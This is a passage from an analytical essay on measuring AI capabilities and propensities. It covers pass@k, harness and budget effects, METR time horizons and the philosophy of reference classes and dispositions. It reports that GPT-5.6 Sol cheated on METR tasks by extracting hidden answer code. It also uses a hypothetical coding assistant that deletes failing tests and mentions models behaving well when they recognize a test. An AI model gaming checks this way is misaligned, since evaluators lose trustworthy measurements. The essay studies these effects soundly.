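A maximum also depends on what the input is allowed to contain. If a prompt contains a complete proof and asks the model to copy it, any model that can copy text will produce a proof of the theorem. Nobody would count that as mathematical ability, but it is harder to judge a case where the prompt includes a hint or a similar worked example, or where a user reads each failed attempt and suggests a better approach. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, raise this problem about recent announcements that AI had solved open problems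 in mathematics. Those successes show what a model and its user can do together, but outsiders can't tell how much of the insight was human, because the users were probably skilled mathematicians and hadn't published their prompts.

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k on multiple-choice questions and hide differences between models. With four options, ten random guesses include a right answer 94% of the time. Suppose one model knows the answers to 20% of the questions, another knows 60%, and both guess on the rest. They score 40% and 70% with one attempt per question, but about 95% and 98% with ten.

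Evaluators can count fewer lucky guesses as successes by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues did this by hand for the grade-school mathematics problems that their models solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 such problems that one model solved, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. Luck therefore explained few of the successes on that set, but evaluators would have to repeat the check for other problems.

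### How a larger budget can reverse a ranking

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities. In the method they studied, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. They used pass@k to compare the trained models with the base models they started from.

With one sample per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of samples grew to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. Another trained model led its base model by almost 30 points with one sample but eventually fell behind.

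For example, suppose 80% of the problems have a familiar solution and 20% need an unusual one. The base model solves a familiar problem 30% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate on familiar problems to 90% but eliminates the unusual approaches.

| Samples per problem | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 24% |
| 5 | 80% | 68% |
| 20 | 80% | 84% |
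| 128 | 80% | 94% |

The trained model can't get past 80% no matter how many samples the user draws, while the base model keeps finding unusual solutions. Which model is "more capable" depends on whether the user draws five samples or twenty.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing abilities easier to sample and doesn't add new ones. One objection is that, as with the random typist, saying that an ability was already there isn't very informative if training raised the model's chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two. This objection is weaker here because the base models overtook the trained ones at a practical number of samples, rather than at a billion.

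The value of a high maximum also depends on whether the user can recognize a correct response. Someone who has to use the first response should choose the trained model, even if the base model could solve more problems in 128 attempts. The experiments covered fairly small models, most of them trained on standard mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce new abilities. Their results show that the number of samples can reverse a ranking, but not that reinforcement learning never expands what a model can do.

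### Two, three or five problems out of 68

In FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open problems mentioned earlier, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying agent setups. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures.

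| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI still reports Astra's score as 3%, because the extra attempts didn't follow the fixed protocol. This keeps the comparison fair to other models, which didn't get extra attempts. But someone asking which conjectures Astra can solve should count all five.

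Even the official score depended on the prices used to calculate Astra's costs. OpenAI hadn't published those prices when the benchmark ran, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra disproved problem 1 during that run and stayed within the cost limit. Its actual prices were about twice as high, which raised the cost to $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed the result. At the provisional prices, the same computation would have scored three out of 68.

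### One model, two scores

Scaffolds can matter even more than money. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. (The scoring takes into account how many actions the model needs compared with people, so these figures aren't simply the share of games it finished.)

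In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The table shows three of the six reasoning effort levels that ARC Prize tested.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
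|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra did much better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first, and cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which was still far ahead, but part of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness.

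OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also improved when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI says the original score was lower because the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. That explanation is plausible, although OpenAI has an interest in higher scores.

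ARC Prize now publishes both results because they have different uses. A common harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The adapter shows more of what a customer could achieve with one company's model and the features built for it. An evaluator looking for the maximum should use the higher score and name the harness that produced it.

### The best of fifty equal prompts

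Astra's 99.9% was also the highest of six scores in the Provider Adapter harness, the lowest of which was 96.7%. It came from high effort, though one would expect maximum effort to do at least as well. Some of the difference may be chance, and picking the highest score favors settings that benefited from chance.

This is selection bias, the effect that raised the score of the best of twenty equal prompts from 30% to 58% in an earlier example. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on 100 test items each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The measured scores will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt should score about 61%. The table shows how this changes with the size of the search.

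| Prompts tried | 100 items each | 400 items each | 1,600 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 50 | 61% | 56% | 53% |
| 500 | 65% | 58% | 54% |

Using four times as many items halves the excess. These figures assume that chance affects each prompt's score independently. If all the prompts are tested on the same items, an unusually easy set raises every score together, so the differences between prompts will usually be smaller.

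On fresh items, the winning prompt's expected score returns to 50%. The evaluator shouldn't pick another prompt if the new score disappoints her, because that would start the selection over.

In practice, some prompts really are better than others. Suppose their true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. The best measured score will then average about 66%, and the winning prompt's true rate will average about 58%. About half of the apparent gain is real, and she needs a fresh test of that prompt to estimate its true rate.

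A proof that Lean accepts is valid however many attempts failed before it, so reporting only successes does little to weaken the claim that a system can succeed. But it misleads readers who take an announced success as evidence of how often the system succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics, that "successes are announced and failures are not".

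### Capability figures that are rates

Many well-known capability figures are averages, so they depend on the choice of situations just as propensity rates do. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% horizon is where this curve crosses 50%. In symbols, with t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve is

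odds of success = (h / t)^b,

where b measures how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If b is 1 and h is 12 hours, the odds are 4 to 1 at 3 hours, so the 80% horizon is 3 hours. The 99% horizon would be only about 7 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could greatly affect the result.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always solve some two-hour tasks and never solve others, rather than solving each one half the time. METR originally measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

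The result also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but these margins can be very wide. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was so wide because the set had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model.

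The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

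Critics also object that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in those companies' own research than METR's chart implies. METR has begun to include less tidy tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

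### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's propensities can affect its measured capability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats the runs in which it cheated.

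| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring how often a model completes a task as instructed, but Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success treats exploiting a flaw in the test as an ability to do the work. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

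METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator who adds a sentence discouraging cheating might therefore get a different horizon, even if the model's technical skill is the same.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Someone who relies on a system repeatedly needs to know whether it will succeed every time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k succeed is p^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. An agent that runs a company's weekly payroll correctly 99% of the time has a 59% chance of completing a year without a mistake.

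From n recorded attempts with c successes, the unbiased estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for four in a row is 70/210, or 33%.

Two agents with the same average can score very differently on this measure. For example, agent A might solve each task on half of its attempts, while agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

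| | One attempt | At least one success in 8 | 8 successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher with a good verifier should choose A, and an operator who can't check the results should choose B if B can do the tasks involved. The ranking also reversed, though less sharply, on the security repairs in CWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed more weaknesses in at least one of four attempts, but GPT-6 Astra fixed more in all four.

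A short run of successes is only moderate evidence of reliability. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at problem 74, so we can be 95% confident that its chance of success there is above about 61%, assuming that the attempts were independent and similar. With four successes in four attempts, as on problem 126, that lower bound is 47%.

### Stating and pricing the limits

Capability evaluators can reply that these choices are much easier to handle than the weights in a propensity rate, because they can publish the number of attempts, the permitted tools and the cost, and let readers decide whether those limits fit their own case. In the FrontierMath Erdős results, for example, going by the cheapest recorded successes, one problem was solved at up to $100 per attempt, two at up to $200, four at up to $500 and five at up to $700. The attempts weren't systematic, but the counts show how an evaluator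 could report results for several budgets at once.

METR has proposed a measure that accounts for price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher produce the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, with up to $10,000 per run. The estimated horizons for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. When METR checked the apparent gains of two of the models, it found they were random noise.

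Limits can also be ordered from stricter to looser. Anyone with $500 to spend can do everything that someone with $300 can, so a larger budget can't lower the best achievable result. A particular setup can still do worse with more computation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, but an evaluator who may use either setting can keep the better one. Reference distributions have no such order, because moving weight from one situation to another can raise or lower a rate.

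A confirmed success also holds under any more generous limits. Astra disproved problem 74 for $47, with access to its tools and the library of mathematics papers that came with them. This doesn't show that Astra could solve the problem with less money, without the tools or without the library.

Whether a model fails still depends on the limits of the search. Astra left 63 of the 68 conjectures unsolved, and 56 of those had two to five completed attempts each. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by October 29, 2026, counting solutions from all sources, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Neither those solutions nor Astra's failures in a handful of attempts show whether Astra could have found them with a larger budget.

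## The reference class problem in probability theory

The coding assistant's deletion rate depended on which tasks an evaluator averaged over. Insurers, doctors and courts have long faced the same difficulty when they estimate a probability for one person from how often something happens among similar people. Every person belongs to many classes with different rates, and choosing which class to use is called the reference class problem.

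### One man and several rates

The English logician John Venn, whose book on probability first appeared in 1866, used life insurance to illustrate the problem. If eight out of ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, an insurer can rely on that figure for a large group of such men. But suppose one of them, John Smith, asks about his own chance of reaching 61. Smith can also be described by his nationality, trade and health, and nothing in logic determines which description is the right one to use.

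Statistics about different classes can all be correct and still give different probabilities for the same person. In Venn's invented figures, 98 of every 100 men aged thirty survive another year, compared with 90 of every 100 residents of India and 20 of every 100 men with cancer. A man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer belongs to all three classes. Rules without exceptions don't cause this problem. If nobody with a certain kind of cancer lives five years, a man who has it won't live twenty, whatever else is true of him.

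When one class lies inside another, Venn advised insurers to keep narrowing the class by adding Smith's characteristics until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in similarity. A class that is too wide fits Smith badly. Venn supposed that 99 out of 100 animals die within a year, but nobody would insure Smith at that rate just because he is an animal. Each added characteristic can shrink the class, though, until it has too few members to give a stable figure. Insurers of Venn's time used roughly this method when they sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous.

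The advice doesn't help when the classes merely overlap. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). Smith, an English consumptive, is deciding whether to go. The table shows two possible cases, each with 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives, with 100 people in both groups.

| | English, not consumptive (900) | English consumptives (100) | Consumptives from elsewhere (900) |
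|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 800 harmed | 100 harmed | 0 harmed |
| Second possibility | 900 harmed | 0 harmed | 100 harmed |

In both rows, Madeira harms 900 of the 1,000 English people and 100 of the 1,000 consumptives, so we can infer nothing about people like Smith from these two statistics. Most of us would guess that his lungs matter more than his birthplace, but as Venn pointed out, that guess comes from medical knowledge, not the statistics.

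Venn added that an insurer could use either rate without losing money, at least until customers learned the prices. English consumptives would then all insure themselves as consumptives, because that premium is lower. In the second possibility, their departure raises the share of harmed people among the remaining English customers from 90% to 100%, and the English premium no longer covers the claims. A rate for a mixed class stays accurate only while the proportions of the groups within it stay the same.

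### The narrowest class with reliable figures

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, named the reference class problem in the twentieth century. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a case where a narrower class would have prevented a mistake. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, recalled that a white woman at his club in Washington handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so none of the black men at the club who were out of uniform were attendants.

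For Smith, the narrowest class is English consumptives, and there are no figures for them. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could settle such a case and that the only remedy was to collect data on the overlap. An insurer can do that, but Smith may have to decide before the data are available.

Sometimes the counts for each class limit what can be true of their overlap. Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten spectators are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. His chance of having paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. But he must have paid, because nine Scouts and two Canadians make 11 payers unless one person is counted twice, and only Alfred is in both groups.

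These numbers are enough to determine whether Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert treat the case as one the data can't settle. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so somebody who paid must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he paid. If eleven spectators had paid, this argument would fail, and Alfred might or might not have paid.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often draw a reasonable conclusion even without data on the overlap. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Of the residents with south-facing apartments, 60% own a car, and of those on the third floor, 40% do. Thorn considers all pairs made up of one person from each group and keeps those in which both own a car or neither does. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of these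 pairs in which both own a car is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

For Robert, this is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.24), or 50%. These pairs include Robert paired with himself, since he belongs to both groups and his car status is the same in each. Thorn argues that the class of matching pairs is more specific than either original class, so anyone who prefers more specific classes should prefer this figure. The formula also gives 50% for Smith in Madeira.

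The formula leaves out the base rate, which is the rate in the whole population. If 10% of all residents own cars and neither floor nor window direction makes any difference, both classes have a rate of 10%. Robert's probability should then also be 10%, but the formula gives 1.2%. The usual correction multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), for the two classes and divides by the odds for the whole population, which correctly gives 10% here. But this assumes that floor and window direction are independent both among car owners and among people without cars. If they aren't, the corrected figure can be wrong too.

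### Refusing to answer for the individual

Venn thought the puzzle arose only because people wanted a figure for Smith himself. In his view, statistics describe long series of people, and both averages are correct for their own series, but neither implies anything about Smith in particular.

The mathematician Richard von Mises turned this attitude into a full theory of probability. For him, a probability belongs to a "collective", and a single event has none. A collective is an endless sequence of events in which the share of some outcome settles toward a fixed value. The sequence must also be random, which means the share must settle toward the same value if we pick out every third event, every event that follows two successes, or events chosen by any other rule that doesn't depend on the outcome of the event being picked.

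This removes the contradiction, but a doctor or an insurer still has to choose a class to make a decision about Smith. In 1977 the philosopher Wesley Salmon set the standard that a proper reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of it changes the rate. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can verify homogeneity from finite data, because it concerns every possible division.

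### Propensities and repeatable conditions

Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that a probability is a property of a physical arrangement, such as a die together with the device that throws it. He called this property a propensity. In one version of the idea, which Rosenthal explains in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, an arrangement has a propensity of strength p to produce an outcome if it would produce that outcome in about 100p% of cases if it were repeated very often. The arrangement exists even if someone throws the die only once, so a single throw can have a probability.

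Rosenthal objects that probabilities don't guarantee frequencies in this way. A fair die could land on six in each of a hundred throws. We can reply that this is extremely improbable, but then we are using probability to explain what probability means.

Philosophers have since developed the idea into single-case theories, which assign a propensity to one particular event in its exact circumstances, and long-run theories, which assign it to a set of repeatable conditions. Donald Gillies defends a long-run theory in *Varieties of propensity* (2000).

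Anyone who uses a long-run theory has to specify which conditions must be repeated. For a coin toss, it might be enough to use the same coin, or the height and speed might have to match as well. If we fix enough details, the coin may land the same way every time. For Smith, we would have to decide whether the conditions include his nationality, his lungs or both, which is the same problem as choosing a reference class. A single-case theorist can include all the circumstances, but they never recur exactly, so nobody can measure the propensity by repeating them.

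Another objection to treating propensities as probabilities is known as Humphreys' problem. Conditional probabilities can run from task to response or from response to task. In the earlier example, the coding assistant deletes the failing test in 40% of tasks of type C, and almost half of all deletions come from such tasks. The 40% could be a propensity, since the task comes first and influences the response. The share of deletions that come from type C tasks can't be one, because a deletion has no tendency to change the task that came before it. *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* (Suárez, 2014) criticizes Gillies's theory for identifying propensities with objective probabilities.

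*The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve both Humphreys' problem and the reference class problem with the causal models of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist. A causal model helps separate conditions that affect the outcome from those merely correlated with it. But we still have to identify the causes, and for Smith that requires the same data on English consumptives that we lacked before.

### Why other theories of probability don't escape

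Many philosophers saw the reference class problem as an objection to theories that define probability as a frequency. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it affects every theory of probability that gives us real guidance.

The classical theory defines probability as the number of favorable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how we list the cases. In a well-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. The chance that a cube has sides no longer than half a meter is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally possible, but 1/8 if all volumes are, because such a cube has at most an eighth of the largest volume. In the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion. The evidence that Smith is English supports a different conclusion from the evidence that he is consumptive. Using all the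 evidence requires a rule for weighing it, and philosophers have proposed many such rules.

The subjective theory treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. If these beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, Smith may give Madeira any probability he likes. He avoids the reference class problem, but he gets no guidance from the theory. If his beliefs should also match known frequencies, he has to decide which frequencies to use. Hájek calls the versions that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

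In a similar debate in medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors interpret probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations to use.

Hájek divides the problem into two questions. The metaphysical one is what Smith's true probability of harm is. Hájek answers that a probability is always the probability of an event given a condition. Smith has one probability of harm given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. These don't conflict, just as a passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground.

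Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind from them:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek treats conditional probability as more basic than unconditional probability. The metaphysical question then disappears, because Smith has no single unconditional probability to look for. Hájek concedes that the epistemological question of which conditional probability Smith should act on remains.

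### Many predictions at once

A hospital that predicts which patients will return within twelve weeks makes thousands of choices of reference class. Roth and Tolbert argue that machine learning doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because a trained model in effect groups similar patients automatically. Two equally accurate models can disagree about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert show that, with enough data, most of this disagreement can be removed, even when there are many predictions.

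The disagreement itself shows that at least one model is wrong. Suppose model A predicts a much higher risk than model B for 1,000 of 10,000 patients. A's predictions for these 1,000 average 30% and B's average 10%. According to the records, 12% of them came back. Whatever the actual rate had been, at least one model would have been off by 10 points or more, because the two averages are 20 points apart.

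Here A is too high by 18 points, so the hospital lowers A's predictions for this group by 18 points. This reduces A's average squared error by 0.18², or 0.0324, in the group and by a tenth of that over all 10,000 patients. The hospital then looks for another large group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. By then the two models nearly agree for almost all patients, and neither is less accurate than at the start.

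Roth and Tolbert consider two models that start with an average squared error of at most 0.1. They estimate that it takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records to make the models' predictions agree to within 5 percentage points for 95% of people, with 95% confidence. These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors. The number of records needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person.

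The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces models that agree, and Roth and Tolbert concede that no amount of data solves the problem for one individual. Models can also agree without being accurate, as when two models both predict the average rate for every patient and so don't distinguish between patients. The hospital's future patients also have to resemble the ones in its records.

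The method could also apply to software that predicts how often an AI model will misbehave on each task, but predicting rare behaviors requires much more precision. If one predictor gives a task a 0.1% risk of misbehavior and the other gives it 5%, their estimates differ by less than 5 percentage points, but the second risk is 50 times the first. The formula behind the estimate of 34,000 records requires ten million times as much data for 100 times more precision, unless the predictors start with a smaller error.

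### A language model with a fixed input

An evaluator can give a language model the same input ten thousand times, whereas John Smith goes to Madeira only once. She keeps the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced), the whole input and the sampling settings the same, and counts how often the behavior occurs. If the model uses tools, she also restores the files and services it works with after each run. She doesn't have to accept less similar cases to get enough of them, as Venn's insurer did, because she can add as many cases to the narrowest class as she can pay to run.

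The elicitation probability p(x) also fits Hájek's view that conditional probability is basic. It is conditional on the input, so it can be defined without knowing how common the input is, even for a prompt that no user has ever sent.

The evaluator can narrow the class further by also fixing the seed, the starting value from which computers usually generate random numbers. If the hardware does its arithmetic in exactly the same way, she then gets the same response every time, and the chance is 0 or 1. Under Reichenbach's rule, she should apparently use this narrower class.

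But the seed normally has nothing to do with the task or the user, and nobody knows beforehand what a given seed will produce, so leaving it out doesn't mix groups that an operator could have told apart. Repeated responses to a fixed input come very close to one of von Mises's collectives, because every third response, or every response drawn on a Monday, should show the behavior at about the same rate as the full set. The responses also come close to Salmon's homogeneous class, as long as we don't sort them by seed or content.

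The table shows how the answer for the coding assistant changes with what is held fixed.

| Question | What is held fixed | Chance of deleting the test |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in one run with a known seed? | Model, settings, input and seed | 0 or 1 |
| How likely is a deletion in situation C? | Model, settings and input | 40% |
| How likely is it in an everyday task? | Model, settings and the everyday mix of tasks | 0.07% |
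| How likely is this model to delete a test? | Model and settings | Undefined until someone chooses the situations |

*A Modest Proposal About Chance* distinguishes the general probability that an arbitrary roll of two fair dice comes up double six from the probability that a particular roll on a particular day does. A general probability always has a reference class. A model's deletion rate is a general probability, so any statement of it is incomplete without a set of tasks.

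Fixing the input also takes some care, because a company that serves a model over the internet can change the model, its hidden instructions or its settings without telling anyone. A customer who sends the same message in June and in August may therefore be measuring two different probabilities. An operator with complete records, though, can rerun a past incident many times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. If the assistant deleted a test yesterday, the operator can restore the same task and run it 500 times to find out whether the deletion was a rare lapse or what the model usually does in that situation.

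### A task that hasn't arrived yet

Now the operator wants to know how likely the assistant is to delete tests in the next task, which she hasn't seen. She knows only that it will come from a certain customer and be marked urgent. In her records, the assistant deleted tests in 1% of this customer's tasks and in 10% of urgent tasks, compared with 0.07% of all tasks. This customer has never sent an urgent task.

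She is in the same position as Smith because both classes apply and neither contains the other. She could use 1% or 10%. Thorn's formula gives 0.1%, which is lower than either, even though both facts about the task are warning signs. Correcting for the base rate gives about 60%, if she assumes that the two signs are independent both among tasks with deletions and among tasks without. The four estimates for the same assistant range from 0.1% to 60%.

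The chance she wants is again a weighted average of p(x), but the weight on each situation x is now the chance that a task fitting what she knows beforehand turns out to be x. She can measure p(x) for any situation she can write down, so the reference class problem affects only the weights. These depend on the customer and the people who write the tasks, so she can't learn them by sampling from the model. To estimate them, she needs records of the tasks people send, and she has to decide which past tasks resemble the next one.

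If she can wait until the task arrives, she no longer needs the weights. She can copy the task into an isolated test environment, run it 200 times and check how often the assistant deletes the test. In situation C, she should see about 80 deletions and can give the job to a person. This works only if the copy is faithful, since a model that detects the test environment is in a different situation. The method also takes too many resources for most tasks, and it would usually miss a behavior that occurs once in ten thousand runs.

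## Abilities and dispositions in philosophy

Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. People call a glass fragile without listing the ways someone might drop it, but nobody can calculate how likely a model is to delete tests without choosing a set of tasks. Voudouris and colleagues treat a model's capabilities and propensities as dispositions that come in degrees, so it matters to evaluators what it means to have a disposition.

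### Glasses that wouldn't break

On the simple conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) argues that this analysis is false and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin.

In Lewis's example, a sorcerer likes a fragile glass that is physically identical to others from the same production line. He leaves it alone, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. The glass therefore wouldn't break if someone struck it, though until then it is as fragile as the others. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test, and philosophers call whatever removes it a fink. Finks can also add a disposition. Martin imagined a machine that makes a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it, so current would flow on contact even though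 the wire isn't live beforehand.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass in thick packing material won't break when it falls, but it is still fragile. Similarly, a poison doesn't kill someone who has taken the antidote.

Under Lewis's repair, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to break the glass if the glass kept that property long enough afterward. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because its structure would have caused it to break if he hadn't changed it. The definition holds only that property fixed, because if everything inside the glass stayed the same, it couldn't bend or vibrate, and so it wouldn't break.

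The property has to be intrinsic because of cases like Lewis's Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the dangerous disposition is his brother's.

The packed glass remains a problem for the analysis, because it keeps its structure after the blow and doesn't break. Lewis prefers to describe the stimulus more exactly, for example by defining a poison as something that kills when taken without its antidote. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the standard view is now that the conditional analysis is false, although a few philosophers still defend the simple version.

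Software around a language model can act as a mask. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin imagine a content filter that stops every harmful response before the user sees it. The model can still produce such responses, but the service as a whole can't. A company that swapped in a weaker model whenever someone asked about explosives would be more like the sorcerer.

A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test is harder to classify. Its parameters stay the same, like the structure of the packed glass, but the interference comes from the model itself. A common response to finks and masks, described in *Teleological Dispositions*, is to ask what a thing would do without external interference, but that wouldn't help here. An evaluator can instead treat the signs of a test as part of the situation and measure behavior with and without them.

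### A suitable proportion of cases

Another way to deal with masks is to make the conditional very precise. For example, a glass might count as fragile if it would break after falling exactly one meter through ordinary air onto a surface of a stated hardness. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) rejects this approach too. *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter, 2011) explains Manley and Wasserman's examples.

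One example is a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It survives heavy blows but breaks if it lands on one corner at a particular angle and with a particular force. The precise conditional might describe exactly that fall, and by that test the block would count as fragile. A crystal glass, on the other hand, might survive one particular fall and break in all the others. The glass is fragile even if the precise conditional describes the one fall it survives.

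Conditionals also don't easily capture differences of degree. "It would break if it fell" is either true or false of a glass, but one glass can be more fragile than another. Some dispositions have no particular trigger. A talkative man may talk when he is happy or sad, alone or in company, so we can't say what to put after "if".

Manley and Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. The crystal glass would break in most falls and the block in very few, so only the glass is fragile. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of falls. For the talkative man, the relevant cases are situations of any kind.

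Vetter accepts the main idea but asks what happens if the outcome of each fall is partly a matter of chance. A plate with a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall is surely fragile, but there is no kind of fall in which it definitely would break. One solution is to count the falls in which it probably would break. That requires two thresholds, one for the chance of breaking in each kind of fall and one for the share of falls that meet the first threshold.

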